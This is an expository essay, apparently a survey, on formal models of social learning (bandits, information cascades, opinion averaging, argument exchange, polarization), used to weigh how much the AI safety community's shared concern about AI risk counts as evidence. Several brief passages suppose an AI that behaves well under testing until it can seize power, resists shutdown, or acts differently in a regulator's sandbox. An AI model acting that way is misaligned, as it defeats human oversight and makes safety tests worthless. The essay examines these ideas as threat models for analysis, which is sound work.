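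The first result is that, even with these advantages, a learner who asks for help in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero is almost certain, in the worst case, to cause a catastrophe eventually, although the mentor could have avoided it with certainty. She has to guess in too many unfamiliar situations, and the small risks add up. If she guesses wrong in 10,000 rounds and each wrong guess carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, she has about one chance in 22,000 of avoiding one.

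The second result is positive but further assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes. Under this assumption, Plaut and colleagues give a method by which the learner eventually avoids catastrophe almost as well as the mentor, while the share of rounds in which she asks for help goes to zero, though possibly very slowly. If one number can describe a situation, the bound on her questions over a million rounds is about 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. If it takes ten, the bound is about 720,000. The 2025 paper extends the positive result to learners who must also earn high rewards in a world with irreversible changes.

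A surgeon can supervise an AI system that operates on patients because surgeons already know how to operate. No one has lived through the arrival of AI systems far more capable than people, so no one can serve as a mentor for it. According to Plaut and colleagues, learning is also possible if all errors are recoverable or if the learner has enough prior knowledge to avoid the fatal ones. Tests in sealed environments rely on errors being recoverable, while theoretical arguments about AI risk are meant to provide the prior knowledge. Local generalization is also disputed because people disagree about how closely present systems resemble the ones they fear.

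### Build or hold back

Suppose someone nevertheless treats AI risk as a two-armed bandit whose arms are "build" and "hold back". Holding back has a roughly known payoff, like drug X. Building has a higher payoff if advanced AI is safe and ends in catastrophe if it is not. This problem is much closer to "Heaven or Hell" than to the doctors' problem. If ten laboratories build at once, their trials of what happens to humanity are not independent, because a catastrophe in one would end them all. A good result is also hard to interpret. It shows that this year's systems did no terrible harm, but next year's will be different and more capable, as if the company had changed the formula of drug Y after every batch.

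People who wrongly hold back may still never discover their mistake, as in the bandit model. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones as well. They used it to explain why people and organizations seem averse to risk and change, which others usually attribute to their character.

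The effect can occur without prejudice. For example, 100 diners try a new restaurant that is, on average, exactly as good as their usual one. Each meal is equally likely to be one point better or one point worse. After the first meal, 50 diners rate the restaurant at −1 and never go back. The other 50 return, and half of them have a bad second meal, which lowers their average to 0. The 100 ratings now average −0.25, although the true value is 0. The average is too low because people who overrate the restaurant return and can correct their mistake, but people who underrate it don't return. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extends the theory to people who try a disappointing option less often instead of abandoning it. A slowdown in AI development could therefore have a milder version of the same effect.

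This mechanism applies only partly to AI. A society that holds back from AI might stay too fearful, like the diners who stay away. But an overconfident society might not be able to correct its view without serious harm, as the returning diners do, because a bad outcome could be irreversible. The hot stove effect also starts with a bad experience, whereas the main grounds for fearing an AI catastrophe are arguments.

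A more basic objection is that the hot stove effect occurs only when people's beliefs affect what evidence they get, and people who believe in AI risk do not control whether anyone builds AI. The effect would describe them better if they gained enough political influence to stop development.

Evidence that arrives regardless of what people believe may still be uninformative. Some people expect an AI system with the wrong goals to behave well until it is strong enough to get away with behaving badly. If they are right, years of good behaviour are about equally likely whether or not the risk is real, so the TV of this evidence is close to 0.

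But if bad behaviour would raise a person's credence in the risk, consistency requires that good behaviour lower it at least a little. Suppose she thinks that a model will misbehave in a certain test with probability 0.3 if the risk is real and 0.1 if it is not. Misbehaviour then triples her odds that the risk is real, while good behaviour multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Starting from a credence of 0.1, she should move to 0.08 after one good result and to just under 0.01 after ten independent ones. If she updates on every failure but ignores every pass, the error is in her own reasoning and is not caused by the network.

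### When deployment is the test

Economists have modelled a society deciding how fast to adopt AI while still learning about its harms. Their advice depends heavily on how the society learns. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), it learns by waiting. A new technology may cause a disaster, and each year without one makes people more confident that none is coming. If μ is the probability of an eventual disaster and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ) while no disaster occurs. If one does occur, some industries that use the technology cannot switch back.

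They find that society should adopt the technology gradually. In their numerical example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the industries using the technology would be unable to abandon it. μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. A more promising technology should be adopted more slowly because its possible damage grows along with its abilities, and because a short delay sacrifices little when the long-run gains are large.

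Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out how much this depends on "lab learning", or learning without adoption. The alternative is learning by doing, where harms come to light only in use. In Gans's two-period model, society adopts AI to a degree x between 0 and 1, gains b per unit, and suffers damage d per unit if AI is harmful, with d larger than b. Under learning by doing, if the technology is harmful, society finds this out after the first period with probability x. Otherwise it finds out only after its last decision, too late to use the knowledge.

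The table shows how much AI society should adopt in the first period if b = 1, d = 4 and second-period payoffs count 90% as much as first-period ones. In the lab-learning rows, the laboratory detects a real harm half the time. The figures follow from Gans's payoff equations.

| Assumption | 20% chance of harm | 27% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Learning by doing, reversible | 100% | 100% | 100% |
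| Learning by doing, irreversible | 69% | 45% | 0% |
| Lab learning, reversible | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Lab learning, irreversible | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A society facing a 35% chance of harm from AI should adopt it everywhere or nowhere, depending on whether it learns through use and can reverse adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning does not depend on adoption, arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. They grant that early adoption might speed up learning, but leave this to later work.

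Neither model has human extinction as its main subject. Gans is mostly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. Still, the equations show what changes when a technology cannot be half-adopted. If adoption is irreversible and society would adopt fully after a first period without bad news, its expected payoff under learning by doing is

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

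where δ is the weight on the second period. The second term is the value of learning. It is greatest when x is one half, and it vanishes at both ends. With no adoption there is no signal, and with full adoption the signal comes when society has nothing left to hold back. Schools or banks can adopt AI by halves. But if the first sufficiently powerful system is enough to cause a catastrophe, x is in effect either 0 or 1, and deployment teaches nothing that anyone can use.

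As an alternative, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator choose between releasing a system immediately and first testing it in a "sandbox", then use any test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They show that this policy achieves the best outcome for society in their model. Taxes on harm do not, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what they expect. For existential risk, the value of a sandbox depends on whether a dangerous system would behave differently in it from a safe one. If it would not, the TV of the test is 0, and the regulator learns nothing from the trial about whether the system is dangerous.

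## Models in which opinions spread without new evidence

A regulator who learns nothing from a trial can still ask people what they think. Those people hear one another's opinions, so they can come to agree without anyone making a new observation. Several models show how much an outsider can learn from such agreement. They don't involve payoffs or experiments, so their mechanisms, unlike the bandit model's, still work when feedback is missing.

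### Copying other people's verdicts

An information cascade begins when people see what others chose but not why, and each does best to follow the others regardless of what she privately knows. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced the term. One of its examples is a referee who learns that two journals have already rejected an article. This gives her a reason to lean towards rejection too, and if she rejects it for that reason, a referee at a fourth journal learns nothing about the article from her decision. Abhijit Banerjee also published a similar model in 1992.

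Zollman explains cascades with a bag of marbles that is equally likely to be two-thirds red or two-thirds blue. People take turns to draw a marble, look at it in private, put it back and announce which colour they think is more common. Anyone who finds the two possibilities equally likely tosses a coin to decide which colour to announce.

Ann draws a red marble and says "red". Everyone can tell what she drew, so the odds that the bag is mostly red are now 2 to 1. If Bob draws red, he also says "red". If he draws blue, his marble cancels hers and he tosses a coin to decide what to say. Bob says "red", which he would do five times in six if the bag were mostly red and four times in six if it were mostly blue, so his announcement multiplies the odds by only 5/4, to 2.5 to 1. Carol draws a blue marble, which for her halves the odds to 1.25 to 1, so she still says "red". She would have said it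 with either marble, so nobody learns anything from her announcement, and everyone after her also says "red" whatever they draw.

After a hundred people in a row have said "red", the odds are still 2.5 to 1, a credence of about 0.71. Ann alone would have been right 67% of the time, so the other 99 people have improved accuracy by about five percentage points. If all hundred had shown their marbles, the group would have picked the wrong colour less than one time in a thousand. By Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula, a cascade has begun after the first two people 78% of the time, and ten people answer without starting one about one time in 2,000. With this bag, 29% of cascades settle on the wrong colour.

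A cascade is easier to correct than the doctors' lock-in because people already have the evidence that would correct the group but don't share it, whereas nobody in the lock-in produces it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept junior judges from simply following their elders. A single public disclosure can also end a cascade. If someone shows everybody a blue marble from the bag, the odds drop to 1.25 to 1, and the next person who draws blue will say "blue". Belief in AI risk has survived the published objections of critics such as Thorstad, which counts slightly against explaining it as a pure cascade, although believers may not regard those objections as contrary evidence.

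*Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 1996) proves that a group can settle permanently on the wrong choice if and only if there is a limit to how strong one person's private evidence can be. One marble can only double or halve the odds, so here a wrong cascade can last forever. Suppose instead that mostly blue bags also contain one green marble, and mostly red bags contain none. If the bag is mostly blue and everybody is saying "red", someone eventually draws the green marble and says "blue". The people after her realize that no ordinary marble would have made her disagree, so they follow her. A long run of "red" also becomes evidence that the bag is mostly red, because someone would probably have drawn a green marble if there were one. Groups still settle on the right choice eventually if private evidence can be arbitrarily strong but is never conclusive,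 although the average wait can then be infinite.

Nobody seems to have the equivalent of a green marble for existential risk from AI, because the observation that would settle the question comes too late or not at all. A cascade on this question would therefore have to end in some other way, such as by people announcing probabilities instead of only verdicts. If Ann says "67% red", Bob will answer "50%" or "80%" depending on his marble, so everybody can work out what he drew. Rounding can hide this information. In one of the 2021 survey's examples, each person's evidence is right only 51% of the time, and people who choose among 49 evenly spaced probabilities do no better than people who choose among three, because everyone rounds to 50% and nobody learns anything from the announcements.

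Laboratory groups do fall into cascades, though not exactly as the model predicts. How well the model fits the AI safety community depends on what its members show one another. A person who signs a statement of concern reveals only a conclusion, while someone who publishes an argument like Carlsmith's also reveals at least some of the reasons for it. The model better describes outsiders who know only that certain prominent researchers are worried.

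### Averaging opinions

In a cascade, each person speaks once. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a model in which each person repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of her own and her neighbours' opinions. Economists call this linear pooling or DeGroot learning.

Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, works through an example with three people, here named Dora, Emil and Fay, who each update their opinion every round to a weighted average of the group's opinions. Dora weights all three opinions equally. Emil gives half the weight to himself and half to Dora, and Fay gives three-quarters to herself and a quarter to Emil. Dora starts out certain that a claim is true, with an opinion of 1, and the others start at 0. After one round their opinions are 1/3, 1/2 and 0. After two they are 5/18, 5/12 and 1/8, and in the end all three settle on 3/11, or about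 27%. They reach this agreement without any new evidence about the claim.

The consensus is always a weighted average of the opinions people started with:

consensus = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ

Here x is a person's first opinion and s is her influence. The influences add up to 1 and depend only on who listens to whom. Dora's influence is 3/11, and Emil's and Fay's are 4/11 each. Only Dora listens to Fay, but Fay has as much influence as Emil because she hardly listens to others.

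Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, ask when such a consensus is accurate. Each person's first opinion is the truth plus an independent error that averages zero. If every error has the variance σ² (a measure of its typical size), then

variance of the consensus = σ² × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The number of independent opinions that the consensus is worth equals one divided by the sum in brackets. If ten people have equal influence, the sum is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, so the consensus is worth ten independent opinions.

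When people give equal weight to themselves and each of their neighbours, and all links run both ways, a person's influence is proportional to the number of people she listens to, herself included. Everyone in a ring of ten people listens to three, and everyone in a complete network of ten listens to all ten, so within each network everyone has equal influence. Both groups therefore settle on an average that counts all ten opinions equally. The complete network reaches it in one round, while the ring needs about 17 rounds to shrink its disagreements to a tenth of their original size.

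In a star, nine people talk only to a tenth person in the middle. Counting themselves, she listens to ten people and the others listen to two each, so her influence is 10/28 and theirs is 2/28 each. The squares of these influences add up to about 0.17, which makes the consensus only as accurate as the average of about 5.8 independent opinions. With a hundred people that number rises only to about 8.5, and it never reaches nine in a star of any size, because the person in the middle always keeps more than a third of the influence. Golub and Jackson prove more generally that, as a society grows, its consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero.

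Unequal influence does harm in linear pooling, but density does not. The reverse holds in small bandit networks, where density predicts failure and inequality in the number of links does not. Golub and Jackson point out that in Bala and Goyal's model a stubborn optimist can save a society, because she keeps trying an action until everybody can see how well it works. In linear pooling she produces no results, and her opinion carries only as much weight as her position gives it. Linear pooling therefore supports the complaint that AI safety researchers all listen to the same few people, but not the complaint that they all talk to one another.

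This complaint assumes that everyone is equally reliable. Zollman notes that the best network gives more reliable people more links. In the ten-person star, the person at the centre has five times the influence of each of the others, which is exactly right if the variance of her errors is a fifth of theirs. An outsider would normally check this by comparing past opinions with outcomes.

### Opinions that share a source

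Golub and Jackson's result needs independent errors, and people who read the same essays don't have them. Suppose that any two people's errors have a correlation r of 0.3, as if 30% of the variance of each error came from a source that everybody shares. For n people with equal influence,

number of independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A hundred such people are worth 100/30.7, or about 3.3, independent opinions, and even a million would be worth no more than 1/0.3, also about 3.3. Averaging cancels the part of each error that is unique to one person, but the shared part passes into the consensus in full, whatever the network looks like, because the influences add up to 1. The table shows how many independent opinions a consensus is worth.

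| Network | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people, ring or complete | 10 | 2.7 |
| 10 people, star | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 people, ring or complete | 100 | 3.3 |
| 100 people, star | 8.5 | 2.6 |

This supports discounting the AI safety community's agreement much better than the bandit model does. Suppose an outsider has a credence of 0.1 in the risk, and hearing one worried researcher's opinion would double her odds, raising her credence to 0.18. A hundred independent researchers who were equally worried would leave her almost certain. If the hundred are worth only 3.3 independent opinions, she should move to about 0.5, so even after a heavy discount their agreement should raise her credence substantially.

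The discount depends on whether people drew their views from the same source, not on how closely the researchers are linked. It should also apply to a hundred strangers who all formed their view from one book, or to a hundred sceptics who shared a source.

The size of the discount is also hard to establish. A correlation of 0.1 between people's errors would make the hundred opinions only as informative as about nine independent ones, but nobody can measure that correlation without knowing the truth. If a hundred people give similar answers to a question that nobody can settle, they may share a mistake or they may all be right. An outsider can find out what they have read and whom they have worked with, but she has to judge how much shared error resulted.

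The same difficulty affects the best-known argument for trusting large groups, the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose people answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right with probability p. If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. With p at 0.6, the majority is right 75% of the time in a group of 11 and 98% of the time in a group of 101. If p is below one half, larger groups do worse. With p at 0.4, the majority in a group of 101 is right 2% of the time.

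Suppose 60 people out of 100 say a danger is real. An outsider who accepts Condorcet's assumptions should multiply her odds that it is real by p/(1 − p) once for each vote in the majority's lead of 20, where p is each person's chance of being right. If p is 0.6, this multiplies her odds by about 3,300. If p is 0.5, it leaves them unchanged, and if p is 0.4, it divides them by about 3,300. Anyone can estimate p for weather forecasters by counting how often they were right, but no comparable count exists for existential catastrophes. People could use success on other questions instead, but they would then have to argue that the skill carries over. A sceptic who thinks some bias misleads most of the group in effect puts p below one half, so she should treat each additional believer as evidence that the danger is not real.

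### Counting the same evidence twice

People who treat every report as new evidence become more certain each time they hear the same opinion, unlike people who average opinions. Suppose that Ann draws one red marble, which justifies odds of 2 to 1. She tells her contacts, and everyone who hears the news passes it on once to all of their own contacts. In a ring of ten people, each of the others hears it twice, and anyone who counts the two reports as two marbles reaches odds of 4 to 1. In a complete network of ten, each hears it nine times, and the same mistake leads to odds of 512 to 1. Denser connections again do harm, but here the reason has nothing to do with trials or payoffs.

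*Truth tracking performance of social networks* (Hahn, Hansen and Olsson, 2020) uses the Laputa framework to study more realistic communication. In its simulations, agents start out undecided and hear from outside sources as well as from each other. Across many simulated networks, the average number of links and clustering (the tendency of a person's contacts to be in contact with each other) accounted for 96% of the differences in how well groups did. Groups with more of either were less competent and more likely to lock into a false opinion, wholly or in part.

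Repetition probably explains part of the harm done by dense networks, since density was no longer harmful in Angere and Olsson's simulations once agents were more selective about what they passed on and stopped repeating old news. If so, a critic of the AI safety community should ask whether its members track where claims come from. Doing so keeps even a close group from counting repeated claims as new evidence, a mistake that a scattered group can also make if it doesn't track sources.

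The formal model in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* shows how far double counting can go. A number of people each measure some quantity over and over, with random errors. An AI system combines their beliefs and reports the result back to them, and they take its report for an independent source, although it contains what they told it. Each side discounts the other's stated confidence by a fixed factor, λ₁ for the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ for each person's trust in the AI. If there are N agents including the AI, the outcome depends on

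(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

This is how much of the people's confidence comes back to them after one trip through the AI. If it is 0.9, an early error fades with each trip. If it is 1.1, the error's weight grows by 10% per trip and is more than a hundred times as large after 50 trips. New measurements keep arriving, but their total weight grows only linearly while the error's weight grows exponentially, so the group becomes certain of a false value with probability 1. With a hundred people, this happens when both trust factors exceed 0.1.

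This lock-in is more serious than the doctors' because good evidence keeps coming in and doesn't help. The general theorem behind it does not require an AI system. If ten people in a complete network each give every other person's confidence a weight of 0.2, the corresponding number is 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, and they lock in. In a ring, where each person has two neighbours, it is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and they find the truth. But the result assumes that people never notice the echo or adjust their trust. The researchers remark that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, which would keep the number down.

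An AI system that summarizes opinions can also change how much influence each group has. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds such a system to linear pooling. Everyone gets one piece of evidence at the start and none afterwards, and people belong to a majority or a minority and talk mostly within their own group. Even without the AI, this separation distorts the consensus. If the majority is twice as large as the minority and people are ten times as likely to have a link within their own group as outside it, the majority has 78% of the influence, although it makes up only 67% of the population. An AI system that retrains quickly on current opinions learns this distortion and feeds it back to people. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that above a certain speed of retraining, practically no way of weighting the training data improves the consensus under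 every pattern of contact and AI use they consider. Some weightings do when retraining is slower, and so do separate systems that each learn about a topic from the people with first-hand knowledge of it.

### Agreement between reasonable people

Agreement can also arise without copying or double counting. In "Agreeing to Disagree" (1976), Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same prior and their present credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence. The prior here covers everything, including how probable each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true. Common knowledge means that each person knows both credences, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

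John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that people can reach agreement by announcing their credences in turn. If there are finitely many things they might have observed, they agree after finitely many announcements. Suppose Ann has drawn a red marble and Bob a blue one. Ann says "67%". Bob works out what she drew and says "50%". Ann can now tell that he drew blue, and she says "50%" as well.

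People who share their credences but not their evidence may agree without having used everything they know. Suppose Ann and Bob each toss a coin in private, and the claim is that both coins landed the same way up. Each has seen only one coin, so each says the probability is 50%. They agree at once and have nothing more to announce, although they would know the answer if they told each other what they saw.

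These theorems involve no experiments or payoffs, so they still hold when there is no feedback. But they assume a common prior, and that assumption fails in the dispute about AI. Of the two people who disagree about a model's resistance to shutdown, one thinks it is three times as probable if the risk is real and the other thinks it is just as probable either way, so they do not share a prior in Aumann's sense. They can know each other's views perfectly and still disagree. If the members of a community took their prior from the same few books, an outsider applying the theorem would expect them to agree whether or not AI is dangerous.

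Other theorems don't assume a common prior but require a great deal of evidence. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two people who watch the same endless stream of observations will come to make nearly the same predictions about the rest of it, provided that neither rules out anything the other considers possible. For example, two people might have credences of 0.1 and 0.9 in a claim and agree that a certain result is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. One such result moves them only to 0.25 and 0.96, but five independent ones move them to 0.96 and 0.9995.

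A theorem about an endless stream of evidence is of little help to a community that must decide before much evidence arrives. The theorem is also about predictions of what people will observe. A believer and a sceptic might come to predict the same result for every laboratory test and still disagree about whether the systems that pass would seize power once they could, because both expect the same test results whether or not the systems would do so.

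## Models in which people exchange arguments

A believer and a sceptic who expect the same test results can still argue about what those results mean. Belief in AI risk spreads largely through such arguments. People read an argument like Carlsmith's, find it convincing or not, and repeat parts of it to others. Models of averaging and copying leave these arguments out. Models that include them also work without payoffs. In these models, a group can go wrong because its members' beliefs affect which arguments they pass on, remember or look for.

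### A true state and a list of evidence

In *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*, Leon Assaad, Ulrike Hahn and colleagues present NormAN, a framework for simulating debates. It represents the world as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which facts make others more or less probable. One of their networks concerns a patient who may have lung cancer. Smoking makes cancer more probable, and cancer makes breathlessness and an abnormal X-ray more probable, though tuberculosis can also cause an abnormal X-ray.

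A simulation runs as follows.

1. The modeller picks a claim, such as "the patient has lung cancer", and makes it true or false.
2. The computer settles the other facts at random, with the probabilities they have given the truth about the claim. If 20% of lung cancer patients have bronchitis, a patient with cancer has bronchitis in 20% of runs. These facts form a fixed list of evidence.
3. Each person learns some items on the list and works out a credence by Bayes' rule.
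4. In each round, a person may draw another item from the list and may pass one item on to her contacts. An item that someone passes on is an argument.

People recognize items they have already heard, so they never count an item twice. They also all know the correct network, so any two people with the same items have the same credence.

Assaad, Hahn and colleagues argue that most models of opinion in groups contain no arguments, and that bandit models contain only a minimal version of them. A bandit produces successes and failures that differ in direction but not in strength, and another trial is always available. Arguments vary in strength, can depend on one another, and may run out. In a NormAN simulation, the debate ends once everyone has heard all the arguments, so if those arguments happen to be misleading, no new ones arrive to correct the group.

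Assaad, Hahn and colleagues first simulated a puzzle from psychology. Groups that lean one way before a discussion often lean further that way after it, which looks like a bias. Their network had three possible arguments for a claim and three equally strong ones against, and in most of 800 runs the group's average credence moved further in its original direction. This can be entirely reasonable. Suppose two people start at 0.5 and each finds a different, independent argument that doubles the odds. Each is now at 0.67, but after they swap arguments both should be at 0.8. Averaging their credences would have left them at 0.67. If members of the AI safety community become more worried by talking to each other, this alone is no sign of groupthink. Whether the shift is reasonable depends on whether they brought different arguments to the conversation or the same one.

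Other simulations compare rules for choosing what to share. Fifty people in a complete network each started with one item. They came to agree when they shared items at random, and more slowly when they mostly shared whatever they had heard last. But when each person shared the item that best supported her current side, their credences stayed scattered.

People who exchange arguments can keep disagreeing because they don't share all the arguments they know. For example, Gina knows one argument for a claim, which multiplies the odds by 4. Hal knows two against it, which multiply the odds by 1/3 and 1/2. Both start from even odds, so Gina gives the claim a probability of 0.8 and Hal gives it 0.14. After each hears the other's best argument, Gina drops to 0.57 and Hal rises to 0.40. Neither has changed sides, so both keep repeating the same argument. Gina never hears Hal's weaker argument, which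 would have brought her to 0.40 too. Neither is dishonest, and people with little time have good reason to lead with their best point.

### When people weigh arguments differently

NormAN's first version assumes that everyone agrees on how strong each argument is, but people who argue about AI risk often disagree about this. *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (Assaad, 2025) relaxes this assumption in a simpler simulation. In each of 100 rounds, ten people each collect a piece of evidence. They then share the evidence itself, average their credences, report only "yes" or "no", or say nothing.

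When everyone read the evidence correctly, sharing it worked best and averaging came second. Yes-or-no reports did worse than silence and often led the whole group to a false belief. Assaad then gave each person a small random bias in reading evidence. Averaging now did best because the biases partly cancelled out, while sharing weak evidence did worse than silence.

The size of the biases explains this last result. If a test gives the right answer 51% of the time, a positive result should raise the odds by about 4%. The most negatively biased people in the simulation multiply every likelihood ratio by about 0.9, so a positive result lowers their odds by about 6%, and more evidence moves them further from the truth. The proxy tests for AI risk may be in this range, where disagreement about what a result means affects beliefs more than the result itself does. However, averaging cannot cancel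 a bias that everyone shares.

NormAN also treats an argument as a report of a fact. The people in the model reason perfectly, so they would never need an objection like Thorstad's, which only points out a gap in the reasoning.

### Arguments that attack each other

In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to represent such objections that records only which arguments attack which others, not their content. Suppose argument A is that AI agents will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Argument B, that agents may have other goals that hold them back, attacks A. Argument C, that an agent with a single overriding goal has nothing to hold it back, attacks B. A set of arguments is acceptable if no member attacks another and, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks it in return. A and C form such a set, at least until someone finds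 an answer to C. The method uses no probabilities, and an unanswered objection defeats an argument completely, however weak the objection may seem.

*Epistemic Effects of Scientific Interaction* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea to simulate science. Three rival theories consist of 85 arguments each, and the best theory contains an answer to every attack on it. Researchers gradually discover arguments and attacks, and they prefer the theory with the most defended arguments, counting only defenses from within that theory. One discovery can reverse this ranking. In an example with seven arguments, a single new attack takes one theory from no defended arguments to three, and its rival from one to none.

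Researchers work in teams of up to five and share everything with their teammates. Once a week they may also meet someone from another team, but they lose a day of research if they do. "Reliable" researchers tell this person about attacks on their own theory, while "deceptive" ones do not mention them. Borg and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times for each combination of settings.

Among reliable researchers, more contact between teams made little difference in groups of up to 20, but helped groups of 30 or more settle on the best theory. There was no Zollman effect, even when a strong rival made the best theory hard to identify. Reliable groups clearly did better than deceptive ones and were only slightly slower. In large deceptive groups, more contact still helped everyone agree on the best theory, but it hardly changed how often that theory had at least as many supporters as any other.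 Zollman therefore summarizes the work as showing that the value of communication depends partly on whether people share arguments against their own position.

Even the highest level of contact in this model falls short of a complete network, so the comparison with the Zollman effect is loose. Borg, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *Examining Network Effects in an Argumentative Agent-Based Model of Scientific Inquiry*, used a more refined model of networks and again found that better-connected groups tended to do better, unless communication took up too much research time. Having researchers respond to an attack by looking for a defence hardly affected success and sometimes slightly reduced it, perhaps because it protected bad theories as well as good ones. A community that is good at answering objections to AI risk may therefore be no more likely to be right.

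*An agent-based model of myside bias in scientific debates* (De Tarlé, Michelini and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar model in which researchers are biased towards their own side. Biased communities were less successful but tended to be less polarized, so a lack of open conflict does not show that a community is doing well. The bias did less harm when the alternatives started with equal numbers of supporters. A community that people join because they are already worried about AI does not start with that balance.

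These simulations assume that the best theory is the one whose defenders can answer every objection. That may be a fair assumption about a mature science, in which many objections come from experiments. But people might be able to answer every objection they can think of to a false claim about a future catastrophe, or fail to answer an objection to a true one.

### How discussion can split a group

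Mäs and Flache (2013) show in *Differentiation without Distancing* how discussion can drive people to opposite extremes even when everyone is open to persuasion. In their main simulations, 20 people discuss an issue with 20 arguments on each side. Each person's opinion depends on only six arguments and ranges from −1 if all six are against to +1 if all six are in favour. When two people talk, one of them learns an argument from the other and forgets the argument that has gone longest without coming up.

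In Mäs and Flache's model, people prefer to talk to others who share their opinions, and a parameter h sets the strength of that preference. At h = 3, someone who agrees with you completely is 8 times as likely to be your next partner as someone half as similar. At h = 8, they are 256 times as likely. Mäs and Flache ran 500 simulations at each value of h. Below h = 3, every group reached consensus. At h = 3, one of the 500 groups split into two camps with opposite extreme views, and splits became more common as h rose.

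In another simulation, 100 people all began neutral, with five arguments on each side. By chance, some learned an extra argument in favour and others learned one against, and each then found partners who had moved the same way. After about 30,000 conversations, nearly everyone was at one extreme or the other. No averaging model can produce this, because in those models people who all start with the same opinion keep it. An experiment with 96 people in discussion groups also supported the idea that exchanging arguments can polarize people even when they are not trying to distance themselves from anyone.

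In Singer, Bramson and colleagues' *Rational social and political polarization* (2018), fifty people discuss a claim with 500 reasons bearing on it, some much weightier than others. In each step, one person tells the whole group one of her reasons. People with unlimited memories come to hold the same reasons after about 61,000 steps on average. When people can remember only seven reasons, and forget one at random when they hear an eighth, this takes about 3,600 steps.

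The outcome changes if people forget reasons that conflict with their overall view before they forget others. For example, a person with seven reasons for a claim, each of weight 1, might hear an objection of weight 3. Her reasons outweigh it by 7 to 3, so she keeps them and forgets the objection. She later does the same with a second objection of weight 3, and then a third. The three objections together would have outweighed her reasons by 9 to 7, but she never remembers more than one at a time. If she had always forgotten her weakest reason instead, the second objection would have changed her mind. Singer and colleagues found that groups whose members forget conflicting reasons first tend to split into opposing camps. They argue that this way of forgetting is reasonable for people with limited memories, since it keeps their reasons coherent.

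The remedy for a split depends on its cause. Mixing people with different views reduces the split in Mäs and Flache's model, but it would not help in Singer and colleagues' model, where people already hear every reason that anyone shares. Written records of objections might help there, because people could then weigh all the objections at once.

Both models are also relevant to what an outsider can learn from a unanimous group. In Mäs and Flache's model, the arguments are evenly balanced, yet each camp ends up unanimous and as extreme as possible. An outsider who met only one camp would be badly misled about the balance of arguments. This is a reason to give less weight to unanimity on either side of the dispute about AI.

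### Sharing predictions and sharing verdicts

People can also tell others what a theory predicts without saying whether they believe it. Hallgren and colleagues separate messages about predictions from messages about beliefs in their simulation of the debate over combustion. Each agent tracks what the oxygen and phlogiston theories predict, and how strongly the evidence so far favours one over the other.

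In one experiment, eight agents measured how much gas a burning substance takes up and eight measured how its mass changes. The phlogiston and oxygen theories predict the same average gas uptake but opposite changes in mass. The true change in mass matched the oxygen theory. When agents shared only predictions, the gas group came to favour phlogiston and the mass group came to favour oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups settled on oxygen.

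In another experiment, all 24 agents first saw evidence for phlogiston. The evidence then changed to favour oxygen, but only four agents could see this clearly. The other 20 switched to oxygen when agents shared their support for the theories. Without this sharing, they had not fully switched by the end of the simulation, 520 rounds later. Sharing only predictions made their predictions slightly more accurate but slowed their change of theory, even compared with no communication.

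Sharing support works in these experiments because the agents with the clearest view have good evidence. If the people whose verdicts spread were confident for bad reasons, sharing support would presumably spread their mistake. Hallgren and colleagues also give their agents both theories from the start, whereas real communities have to think of the alternatives themselves.

### When nobody can find an alternative

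In *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015), the philosophers Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger prove that failure to think of an alternative to a theory can support it without any experiment. Their main example is string theory, a theory of fundamental physics that nobody knows how to test directly. Its defenders often point out that long efforts to find a satisfactory rival have failed.

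A rival here is a different theory that meets the same theoretical requirements, fits the existing data and makes its own predictions. The proof needs roughly these conditions:

1. People are unsure how many rivals exist, including ones nobody has thought of.
2. The more rivals there are, the less likely a search is to find none.
3. The more rivals there are, the less likely the theory is to be right.
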